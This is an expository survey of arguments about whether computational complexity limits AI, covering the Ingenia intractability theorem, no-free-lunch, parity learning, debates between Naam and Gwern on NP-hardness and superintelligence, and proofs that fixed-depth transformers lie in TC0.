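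The proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample from quickly, and according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. It excludes some distributions, but it still allows ones made up of strings that no person would write, and ones whose labels come from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be infeasible to reverse.

Another way to argue for this view is to find a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. With pen and paper, a patient person can carry out any algorithm, including an encryption scheme, so a record of everything people do might contain examples that no fast learning algorithm could work out. Guerzhoy doubts this argument for several reasons. People can't hold much in their heads, so they write down intermediate steps, and if those steps are in the data, the learning problem may become easy. If the steps are left out,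 the problem may be hard only in an uninteresting way. For instance, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that is missing from the data. People may also only ever carry out algorithms that are known or close to known ones, and if the training text includes code for those algorithms, a model could learn from it.

The low pass mark makes this second route harder, because AI-by-Learning averages a program's performance over situations. A program that did well in ordinary conversation would pass even if it failed every time somebody encrypted a message by hand.

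The formal task looks easy if it is about real human behaviour. Suppose behaviours are 20-character messages of lower-case letters and spaces. There are about 4 × 10^28 of them. Even if a billion billion of these were acceptable replies in any given situation, a random string would be acceptable only about once in 40 billion tries. A program that always replies "could you say more" would do far better, since people can say this at almost any point in a conversation. On this reading, a program with one fixed reply meets the standard in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which they say existing systems necessarily fail to meet. The standard is demanding only when the distribution is an arbitrary one in which nothing short of the hidden rule helps.

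Even a proof that no feasible method can reproduce human behaviour would not rule out many particular abilities, because a system can do a task well without doing it as a person would. Chess programs beat every human player and choose moves that no human would consider. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a system can play chess while being unable to do anything else. Much of the evidence they cite is that models behave differently from people under careful testing. That is a good reason not to substitute language models for people in psychology experiments, one of their main concerns, but it is weaker evidence about what models will be able to do.

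The group has sometimes stated the theorem more cautiously. The Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, describes the result as NP-hardness "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is closer to what the proof establishes, though it should also include "or on the data". *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published later, repeats the strong version and does not discuss the arbitrary distribution.

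### Why an average over all problems says little about one

Learning gets its power from the additional assumptions. The standard argument for this is the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other on inputs it has not seen.

A small example shows why. Each of the eight three-bit strings can be labelled yes or no, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible labellings. Suppose a learner sees the right labels for six of the strings and has to guess the labels for the other two, 100 and 110. Four labellings fit what it has seen, one for each combination of yes and no on the two missing strings. Each missing string is labelled yes in two of the four and no in the other two, so any method, however clever, gets exactly half its guesses right on average across the four.

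Now suppose one learner assumes that the label depends only on how many 1s the string contains. It has seen 001 and 011, so it gives 100 the same label as 001, and 110 the same label as 011. The assumption is true for 16 of the 256 labellings, and on those the learner gets every unseen string right. On the other 240 it averages slightly under 47%, so its average over all 256 is still half, as the theorem requires. But if the problems that come up in practice are mostly among the 16, this learner is excellent and the theorem gives no reason to avoid it.

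The learner's assumption is an inductive bias. All real learning methods have one, usually built into the design rather than stated as a rule. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, the kind that first did well on ImageNet. It applies the same small filters across the whole image, so what it learns about an edge or a texture in one corner also applies elsewhere. This suits photographs but would be useless for images made of random dots.

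The Ingenia Theorem is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect. Its hard cases are ones that a short, fast program gets entirely right, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem averages over random tables of labels. For such cases, a bias towards short programs is enough as far as the amount of data is concerned. For example, suppose a yes/no task has one right answer for each input, and some program of at most 1,000 bits solves it. There are fewer than 2^1,001 programs that short. A program that is wrong more than 1% of the time fits *m* random examples with probability at most 0.99^*m*. With 70,000 examples, these probabilities add up to less than 1% over all the bad programs. Any program of at most 1,000 bits that fits all the examples is therefore almost certainly right at least 99% of the time.

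A good program is hard to find because nobody can search through 2^1,001 programs. In the yes/no case that the proof uses, a modest number of examples determines the answer almost completely, so the theorem concerns a shortage of computation rather than examples. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that the number of samples would be astronomical too, and Guerzhoy reads them as assuming that language models need exponentially many examples. A useful bias has to shorten the search by leading training towards a good program without trying the others. We don't know in advance whether a given network has such a bias for a given task. Guerzhoy concedes that, since nobody has trained an AGI, nobody may ever find the right biases for one.

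### A bound that names its function

A more useful bound would apply to a specific function that a particular way of learning cannot find. Hidden parities are a good example. Somebody secretly chooses *k* of the *n* positions in a string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each labelled with the parity of the chosen positions (whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s), and has to work out how to label new strings.

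With *n* = 100, there are 161,700 choices of three positions and about 1.7 × 10^13 choices of ten. Very few examples are enough to identify the right choice. Each example eliminates about half of the wrong choices, so after 60 examples the probability that any wrong set of ten still fits is about one in 67,000.

Solving a system of equations is also a fast way to find the secret set. Each example is an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and the unknowns are whether each of the 100 positions belongs to the set. A little over 100 examples give enough equations to solve for all the unknowns by the elimination method taught in school algebra, in around a million steps.

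Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent rather than by elimination. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in whatever direction reduces the average error. On this problem there is almost no such direction, because finding only some of the secret positions doesn't improve accuracy. A model that has found nine of the ten positions and ignores the tenth is right exactly half the time, the same as a model that has found none.

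If we write the labels as +1 and −1, then for a common measure of error, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is the average, over all inputs, of the label times a function *g* that does not depend on the secret. Different parities are uncorrelated, so if we compute this average for each of the *N* possible secrets, the squares of the results add up to at most the average of *g*². If *g* stays between −1 and 1, the typical result is at most 1/√*N*, which is about 0.0025 for three positions and 0.00000024 for ten. An average over *m* random examples has an error of about 1/√*m*, so detecting a signal this faint in one parameter takes roughly *N* examples, which is 161,700 for three positions and 17 trillion for ten.

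Scaling has a real limit on this task, even though the task can be stated in one sentence. Larger models help at best in proportion to their size, because extra parameters amount to extra chances of finding the signal by luck, while going from ten secret positions to twenty multiplies the number of candidates by about 30 million.

*The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, argues that this impossibility result is preferable to those based on secret circuits because it requires no assumption about P and NP. The calculation above needs no such assumption, but it covers only learners that use the data through averages with limited precision, which is roughly how gradient descent works in practice. It can't cover all learners, because elimination solves the problem quickly. If some labels are wrong, elimination fails, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every *k*. The claim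 that none exists is also an unproved assumption.

The difficulty also depends on what the data contains. Suppose each example shows the steps leading to the final label, starting with the parity of the first two secret positions, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. For the first step, the learner has to find the right pair among 4,950. Each later step adds one position, for which there are at most 98 candidates. The learner can therefore find the same function by checking 5,706 possibilities instead of 17 trillion.

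Text written by people contains many worked steps, in textbooks, proofs, forum answers and commented code. Partial knowledge also helps a model predict text, while it doesn't help with hidden parities. A model that only knows which words are common predicts text better than chance, one that also uses the previous word does better, and grammar improves prediction further. There may be skills in human language for which partial knowledge doesn't help, and the parity bound suggests that models could struggle to learn those. Van Rooij and colleagues would have a much stronger case if they could identify such a skill that people have, that ordinary text does not spell out, and that models need in order to be useful.

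### The argument from evolved language users

In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy adds an argument that does not depend on the details of the proof. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language at a human level. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP are different than accept that such an unlikely event occurred, though he notes that this position is unpopular and held by only some researchers.

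A simpler response is to reject the supposition. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easier cases, and producing language users may be one of them. Guerzhoy makes the same point about human behaviour in his reply to van Rooij and colleagues, and it doesn't require any unusual view about P and NP.

Even so, evolution is limited evidence about machine learning. Whether a problem is "tractable" depends on how the work grows as the problem gets larger, and a single success on one planet doesn't show that rate of growth. Evolution also took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so matching its results could still require far more computation than any data centre can provide. Guerzhoy himself mentions the possibility that life that can talk is extremely rare in the universe, in which case the only creatures able to wonder about it would still live on a planet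 where it had appeared.

A more basic problem is that evolution never had to reproduce an existing language, because languages developed along with the people who spoke them. Dr Ingenia has to find a program that fits behaviour somebody else has already produced. Her task is like breaking a code, which is much harder than inventing one, so the existence of language users doesn't show that learning their behaviour from data is feasible.

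Children are better evidence, because a child does have to match an existing language, and does so within a few years from far less language than a large model sees. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two co-authors use this against ChatGPT, arguing that children can learn from so little because they have innate structure that the models lack. Guerzhoy tentatively classifies this as a claim about learnability. But if it is right, a system with suitable biases can learn human-level language in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no method could. It remains open whether a transformer's biases are suitable, and whether much more text can make up for worse ones. A child also hears words while looking at the things they refer to, and gets answers when it speaks, neither of which a model gets from reading.

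## The view that hard problems rarely stand between a model and a useful ability

Even if training can find a program as capable as a person, computation might limit ability in another way. Most problems worth solving become steeply harder as they grow, so a much better machine might solve only slightly larger ones. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses this argument against the idea that an AI could redesign itself again and again and quickly leave people far behind. His main example is from chemistry. Modelling a molecule exactly means solving the Schrödinger equation, which is hopeless for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but even the fastest and least accurate take about *N*² steps for a system of size *N*.

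Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an *N*² problem, and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. Its twofold advantage lets it build a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The successor's smaller advantage allows a gain of only 19%, and the gains keep shrinking. Their product is 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), and since the exponent never exceeds 1, no successor is more than twice as intelligent as the first AI. An earlier version of the post had the AI building a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself because Naam had divided by √2 instead of multiplying, as ChickenOfDoom, Drachefly and others explain in a forum thread.

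Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, starts from a similar premise in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*. He writes that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers. He infers that people will keep finding work at the edge of what machines can do, and notes that NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than the number of people it employed to do arithmetic in the 1960s. In his account, each increase in computing power has also opened up a new class of problems, which is evidence against Naam's conclusion.

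### The argument in steps

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, wrote out the reasoning that he finds in Naam and, less explicitly, in Myhrvold:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents do.
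4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that a single AI makes little difference, however intelligent it is. Gwern adds a further step: if this is true of each AI, it is true of all of them together. He accepts that the reasoning is valid but considers all five premises questionable or false. He also rejects the further step, because software is easy to copy and billions of programs no cleverer than a person would change the world even if none could solve a larger problem than a person can.

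Gwern finds a counterexample in Myhrvold's own article, which cites chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements so far. On boards of arbitrary size, both games are at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet programs play them far better than any person. The hardness results concern perfect play on boards of every size, while beating people requires only better play than theirs on the usual board.

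### Ways round the worst case

Gwern disputes the first premise by listing seven ways to get round a hardness result, roughly in order of practical importance. The least important is to hope that the result doesn't apply, either because P equals NP or because a quantum computer can get round it, and the other six don't depend on that hope.

Often a method only has to be fast on typical inputs. Quicksort, a common way to sort a list, takes about *n*² steps on the worst lists of *n* items. Merge sort never takes more than about *n* log *n*, yet quicksort is usually faster in practice, though an attacker who can choose the list can still force the slow case. The gap between worst and typical inputs is much wider for SAT, the general form of a logic puzzle. Programs that plan sequences of actions often translate the task into SAT. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planner solved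 a case with 19.89 million variables and almost 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The number of ways to set those variables has about six million digits, but the planner never had to undo a choice.

Sometimes a roughly right answer is enough, as in Naam's own example of chemists who avoid the exact equation. Another option is to use random choices and accept a tiny risk of error. To test whether a 300-digit number is prime, a computer can run a quick check based on a randomly chosen number. A number that isn't prime passes the check at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes 40 independent checks is below one in 10^24. Gwern points out that a few repetitions can make such errors rarer than hardware faults. But few researchers expect randomness to make NP-hard problems easy.

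A method can also be faster because it does a narrower job. A sorting method that learns about the items only by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons for a typical list of a million items. The proof of this bound relies on no unproved assumptions. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a computer can count how often each mark occurs in one pass through the list, then write the marks out in order. This method never compares two marks, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

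People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always detect its location. Gwern gives most weight to tasks that nobody would otherwise attempt, such as using only the image to guess where in the world someone took a photograph. He can't imagine a person beating the neural network built for this, and it hardly matters whether such tasks get harder with size.

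The remaining way around a hard problem is to use more computation, which bears on Gwern's third premise. Complexity classes leave out constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware and how well the program uses it, so two agents can be subject to the same theorem and still differ in speed by a factor of thousands. Gwern also objects that Naam's follow-up post holds the amount of computation fixed, when a capable AI could obtain more. How much extra computation helps depends on the problem. If a task takes *N*² steps, a million times as much computation allows an *N* a thousand times larger. If it takes 2^*N* steps, the same increase adds only about 20 to *N*. Gwern's objection therefore works against the *N*² calculation, but not against the possibility, which Naam also takes seriously, that improving intelligence is exponentially hard. Nobody can tell which case applies without a unit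 for measuring intelligence, and neither writer has one.

### Twenty cities and two million

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, and popular explanations usually illustrate this with the number of possible routes. With 20 cities, there are 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders in which to visit the 19 cities after the first. Reversing a route doesn't change its length, so there are half as many routes to check, about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need almost two years.

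The Held–Karp method, published in 1962, finds the shortest route without checking every possible route. Suppose a traveller has visited Rome, Paris, Vienna and Oslo, ending in Oslo. The best way to continue depends on the current city and the cities left, but not on the order of the earlier visits, so the method keeps only the shortest route through these four cities that ends in Oslo. It does this for every set of cities and every possible last city, starting with the smallest sets and using the stored answers to work out the next ones. There are about 2^20 sets, up to 20 last cities for each, and up to 20 cities that the traveller could have come from just before. This gives roughly 20² × 2^20, or 4 × 10^8, steps, which take the same computer less than half a second.

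Held–Karp's running time still grows exponentially with the number of cities. It can solve 20 cities in half a second, but 60 would take more than 100,000 years, and a machine a thousand times faster could solve only about 29 in half a second. Yet Gwern cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities, for which the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits.

Solvers for such large cases find a good route by making repeated small improvements, and they separately calculate a length that no route can beat. To get that length, they solve an easier problem with looser rules, in which, for example, the traveller may make half a journey between two cities. The shortest length under these rules is at most the length of the best real route. The solver then adds rules that exclude impossible journeys, and the minimum rises. If it reaches the length of the route already found, that route is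 optimal and the solver doesn't need to check the others. Nobody can guarantee in advance that this will be quick, but it works on many maps.

Even when the two lengths differ, the gap between them limits how much longer the route can be than the best possible one. By 2007 there was a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. On a 10,000-kilometre trip, the excess would be less than five kilometres. Removing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation, as Gwern notes, and few hauliers would pay for such a small improvement.

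So the number of possibilities is a poor measure of difficulty. Twenty names can be ordered in 40 times as many ways as there are routes through 20 cities, yet anyone can alphabetize them in a minute or two. Difficulty depends on whether the problem has some structure that lets a method rule out most of the possibilities without checking them. *Introductory Notes* (2026), in the journal *Dædalus*, describes a similar case in biology, where the AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins even though each protein has far too many possible shapes to search.

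### How much a small advantage is worth

If P and NP are different, the limit probably applies to brains as well as computers. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, concludes that whether P equals NP has no bearing on the difference between humans and machines. He says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work but come with no guarantee) than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

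Aaronson's remark removes one reason for thinking that machines must stay close to human level. It doesn't show that they will get far beyond it, because better heuristics might be hard to find or might help only a little. Gwern's answer is that a little can be enough. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, had a rating of 3358, and the highest rating that Magnus Carlsen had reached was about 2882. The standard formula for chess ratings gives Komodo an expected score of

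1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as a 94% chance of winning, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Komodo's lead was large to begin with, but even a small advantage becomes decisive if a contest has many rounds. A player who wins 55% of games wins only 59% of five-game matches, but about 84% of 101-game matches and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. Gwern uses this point to object to the premise that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

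Thin profit margins can also magnify small gains. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of revenue. If a company spends 97 for every 100 it earns, planning software that cuts its costs by 1% raises its profit by almost a third. But the effect depends on rivals not having the software, and many useful tasks aren't contests. A slightly more accurate medical diagnosis is only slightly more useful, no matter how many doctors would have been less accurate.

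Gwern also argues from the brains of animals. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. He thinks each added neuron probably brought less than the one before, but humans still went to the moon and drove many other species extinct. The diminishing returns are his impression, since no scale measures both cats and people. If he is right, Naam could be right that returns diminish and still be wrong about how much ability is left to gain.

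### Problems that stay hard

*Complexity no Bar to AI* drew a reply from lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, in a forum discussion that Gwern archived. The two agree that constant factors, typical inputs and unproved assumptions are valid reasons for caution. But the student argues that many problems are hard in practice and that there are also theoretical reasons for them to be hard. One example is working out who will win a game of Go, and by how much, from a randomly chosen position. The student wouldn't be surprised if a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy couldn't do this before the end of the universe. Gwern replies that random Go positions don't come up naturally.

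Besides chaotic systems and encryption, the student gives more practical examples, including scheduling an airline's flights, proving theorems and checking that a piece of code always does its job. The student says computers will do better than people at such tasks, but their solutions will remain extremely far from the best possible. For flight schedules, that distance is a guess, because knowing it requires a bound like the one for the 1.9-million-city route. If today's schedules are that far from optimal, a better model has plenty of room to improve on them. The student concludes that an AI could dominate humans on hard problems without being omnipotent, which leaves most useful abilities within its reach.

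Despite the success of planning programs, some kinds of SAT input are typically hard. Suppose we take 1,000 variables and write 6,000 conditions at random, each requiring that at least one of three chosen variables has a stated value. A given setting of the variables satisfies one condition with probability 7/8. The expected number of settings that satisfy all 6,000 is 2^1,000 × (7/8)^6,000, which is less than 10^-46, so there is almost certainly no solution. But Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind most modern SAT solvers, needs exponentially many steps to prove this for almost all such lists of conditions. Their theorem doesn't depend on P and NP being different, though it covers only one form of reasoning, and only lists that have none of the structure of a real plan.

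Approximation isn't always available either. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a round trip through a subway network can visit every station exactly once. We can turn this into a travelling-salesman problem by setting the distance between directly linked stations to 1 and every other distance to a billion. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour is as long as the number of stations. If not, it is at least a billion. A method that always found a tour within ten times the shortest would tell us whether the round trip exists, so even this loose guarantee is NP-hard to provide. These constructed distances can make the direct way between two stations far longer than a detour through a third. Real distances never do, which is partly why the near-perfect routes through real cities are possible.

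These cases count against the claim in *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities. A problem's complexity class is a fair first guide to its difficulty. Sorting is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum systems exactly on an ordinary computer appears to be hard in both. A programmer who learns that a problem is NP-hard has good reason to stop looking for a fast, exact method that works on every input. Gwern's examples also come from problems that people have studied intensively because the answers are worth money. They show that there are often ways around the difficulty of such problems, but not that every important problem has one.

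Keith Adams puts much more weight on hardness in his 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published on the site of Pebblebed, an investment firm. He opposes drastic measures to restrain AI, such as an immediate halt to research. He argues that nobody can prove anything about the powers of a "superintelligence" because intelligence has no technical definition. Hardness has one, and it applies to every solver, however clever. Since hard problems arise naturally so often, he expects them to limit any AI, just as they limit people.

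Adams is right that a theorem about all solvers also applies to cleverer ones. His examples are the travelling-salesman problem, SAT, and the problem of packing a bag with the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. But the packing problem is hard only when the weights have a great many digits. With 100 items there are about 10^30 possible selections, yet if the limit is 10,000 grams and each item weighs a whole number of grams, a computer can find the exact answer in about a million steps. It builds a table of the best value for each limit up to 10,000 grams, adding one item at a time. To show that hard problems limit an AI, Adams would need tasks for which no such method helps, and evidence that the AI can't achieve its aims without solving them.

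Gwern himself says that anyone who wants to show that computing resources limit AI needs a much more detailed analysis linking those resources to performance on actual tasks. The case for diminishing returns has since moved in that direction. Drawing on a background in complexity theory, a writer for Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those seen in chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time *T* it is about *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than steady growth. The writer doesn't claim to have proved that this will happen, but says that believers in runaway growth have to rule it out.

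Naam's September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, relies mainly on measurements. He estimates that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel finishes work sooner but quickly stops helping with harder problems. Naam says new data or a breakthrough in method could change both conclusions. He also accepts that AI is already superhuman at games and is becoming so in the most formal parts of mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Playing Go and proving theorems are both on Gwern's list of tasks in difficult complexity classes.

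## The view that bounds hold for a named design with fixed resources

Gwern asked for an analysis that links computing resources to performance on actual tasks. A separate line of research provides something like this on a small scale. Each proof shows that one design, such as a transformer with a fixed number of layers, cannot do one precisely defined task. Most of these proofs do not cover other designs or what AI in general can achieve.

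### Many calculations side by side, few in a row

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and then a small network processes each position separately. The computer can do this for all positions at once, but no layer can start until the one below it has finished. A model with 32 layers therefore processes a prompt of 10,000 tokens as 10,000 parallel streams of calculation, each 32 layers long, and a longer prompt adds streams but not layers.

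Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what this shape implies by comparing transformers with circuits. Their circuits use threshold gates, which read any number of bits and check whether at least *k* of them, or at most *k* of them, are 1. Such a circuit can find the parity of 100 bits with 101 gates in two layers, whereas circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need exponentially many. The first layer has 100 gates. For each odd *k*, one gate checks whether at least *k* bits are 1, and for each even *k*, one gate checks whether at most *k* − 1 are. Exactly 51 of these gates output 1 if the number of 1s is odd, and exactly 50 do if it is even. The gate in the second layer checks whether at least 51 of them output 1.

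TC0 is the class of yes/no problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve using a fixed number of layers for all input lengths and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that one simple program can write out the circuit for each length. Otherwise the circuits could have the answers to uncomputable problems built in.

Researchers have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, mainly because a transformer layer adds and multiplies many numbers at once, which a few layers of threshold gates can also do. The proof assumes that the model answers in one forward pass, without reading back its own output. It also assumes that the number of bits in each stored number grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. This second assumption is generous, because real models use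 a fixed 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

If TC0 and P are different classes, as most researchers believe, no such transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size exactly, though an ordinary computer does this quickly by elimination. The limit therefore concerns tasks that are easy for a machine that can take many steps in a row, and has little to do with NP-hard problems. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and parallelism is what makes training on a huge scale practical. They also speculate that the restriction might help models learn by narrowing the range of rules they can represent.

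A theorem about inputs of every length is hard to apply to a model that accepts a limited number of tokens. For any maximum length, a large enough circuit with two layers can store the answer to every possible input, so the theorem alone rules out nothing at that length. Merrill and Sabharwal say that transformers may easily solve short instances of the problems such theorems cover. To predict what a real model can do, we need to know how short the input must be.

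### Five objects and a list of shuffles

The standard example is the simple task of tracking the positions of shuffled balls. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes a document that lists swaps among five balls and then asks where one of them ends up. If places 1 to 5 hold balls A, B, C, D and E, swapping the balls in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2 changes the order to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA. A list can also contain larger shuffles that move all five balls at once. Someone following the list has to remember only the current order, which is one of 120, but they take one step for each instruction.

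The work can go faster with enough helpers. The first two swaps together move the ball in place 1 to place 5, the one in place 3 to place 1 and the one in place 5 to place 3. A helper can work this out without knowing which balls are there. If each helper merges two neighbouring instructions into one, a list of 1,000 shrinks to 500, then to 250, and after ten rounds a single instruction remains. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round.

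Some tracking tasks need even less. Whether a light is on after 1,000 instructions depends only on whether somebody pressed the switch an odd number of times, and threshold gates can compute that in two layers. This works because the order of the presses doesn't matter. The order of shuffles does, and nobody knows a method that tracks five shuffled balls in a fixed number of rounds.

There is a good reason to think that no such method exists. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. In 1989 Barrington proved that tracking five balls is as hard as anything in NC1. His proof makes the balls act as logic gates. Take two bits and two shuffles, X and Y, and write these instructions:

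1. Do X if the first bit is 1.
2. Do Y if the second bit is 1.
3. Undo X if the first bit is 1.
4. Undo Y if the second bit is 1.

If either bit is 0, the shuffles cancel and the balls end where they started. If both are 1, the balls end up in a different order for suitable choices of X and Y. Anyone who can track the balls can therefore tell whether both bits are 1, which is what an AND gate does. With five balls, we can choose X and Y so that the resulting shuffle can itself serve as X or Y in a longer list, which lets us nest the trick as deeply as we like. With four balls, everything cancels after a few levels of nesting.

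If threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers could track five balls through lists of every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same. Most researchers believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. As Merrill and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. The claim that a transformer cannot track five balls in one pass therefore depends on an unproved assumption, just as arguments from NP-hardness do.

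Some more familiar tasks contain the same problem. Merrill and colleagues find it in working out a chess position from a list of moves that gives only the starting and final squares of each move, and in working out what a piece of Python code does. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) gives a similar proof for following five objects through a video.

Merrill and colleagues show that state-space models, a rival design that seems to keep a running memory of the text, are also in TC0. The recurrent network, an older design, updates its memory after each token in a way that depends on the memory's current contents, and it can track the balls with a single layer. A small change to the state-space design gives it the same ability. The limit comes from how a design arranges its calculations, and engineers can remove it. In 2024, however, it was unclear whether the altered design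 would work well in large language models.

### How far a few more layers go

A transformer needs few extra layers to handle much longer lists, because merging shuffles in pairs takes few rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a list of *n* shuffles (the brackets mean rounding up). A small model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 32 layers, which by this formula are enough for at least 64 shuffles, and a large one has 80, which are enough for at least 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.

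The formula shows only that suitable parameters exist. To see what models learn in training, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 shuffles. They used 60 of the 120 possible shuffles, a subset that is just as hard to track. For each model size, they recorded the longest list on which their best model was at least 95% accurate. On the curve they fitted, a 6-layer model can track about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer model about 310. Doubling the list's length takes about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula.

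Width, how many numbers the model uses to represent each position, helped much less. In models with 6 layers, making the width eight times larger raised the length from about 9 shuffles to about 30. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the one with 24 layers. This agrees with another of their theorems, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input's length. The benefit of extra parameters on this task therefore depends greatly on whether they add width or depth.

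*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, a forum post, describes this kind of limit with an invented debate about machines that sort lists by a slow method. The sceptics keep naming a length that they say the machines will never manage, and they keep being wrong because the method works at every length. But they are right that the method wastes resources and that its need for them will eventually stop progress. The same is largely true of a 6-layer transformer that tracks shuffles by being very wide.

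Checking whether a route connects two points in a network also takes only a logarithmic number of rounds, because each round can combine short routes into ones twice as long. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction handles 128 points with 32 layers, but it also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million for 128 points. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) links the minimum number of layers for this task to a conjecture about networks of parallel computers, so that minimum is also unproved. Solving linear equations probably remains out of reach even for transformers whose depth grows logarithmically.

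Trained models do seem to discover the pairwise method. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that transformers trained on shuffles learn a version of it, sometimes after first using a shortcut that narrows down the possible orders. General-purpose language models do far worse. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model lists of just two shuffles. It got 3 of 100 right without writing intermediate steps and 96 right when it wrote them out. Without the steps, its usual mistake was to copy the latest shuffle as its answer.

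This result does not confirm the theorem, because nine layers are enough for two shuffles and models of this size have dozens. The model failed at a task its design can express, so the explanation must lie in its training or in how Lee prompted it. Lee, who works for a company that develops its own tracking method, likewise says that a bound for arbitrarily long inputs does not show why a model makes mistakes on short ones.

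### Joining two facts

Some bounds on transformers need no assumption about TC0. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study questions that require joining two facts from the prompt. For instance, the prompt contains the name of Frédéric Chopin's father and that man's birthday, and the model must give the birthday of Chopin's father. This is function composition, because the answer is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* gives a person's father and *f* gives a person's birthday.

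Their theorem concerns a single layer with *H* attention heads, which are units that each collect information from the text in their own way. Each head outputs *d* numbers of *p* bits. If the prompt lists both functions for *n* people, the layer must sometimes answer wrongly whenever

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*

The proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye holds the sentences that describe *f*, Grace holds those that describe *g*, and Xavier holds the question. Each head computes a weighted average over the whole prompt, which is one sum divided by another. For each head, Faye can add up her part of both sums and send Xavier the totals, which are *d* numbers for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom. All the heads together need *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. But Faye doesn't know which value of *f* Xavier will need, because that depends on Grace's sentences. To be ready for every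 case, she would have to describe *f* completely, which takes *n* log₂ *n* bits because there are *n^n* possible functions.

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 heads with 64 numbers each. If each number has 16 bits, Faye can send 12,480 bits, and the theorem takes effect at about 1,220 people. A prompt about that many people has more than 2,400 sentences, but GPT-2 accepts only 1,024 tokens. The guaranteed error is also small at first, 14% at 2,000 people, and it never exceeds a third.

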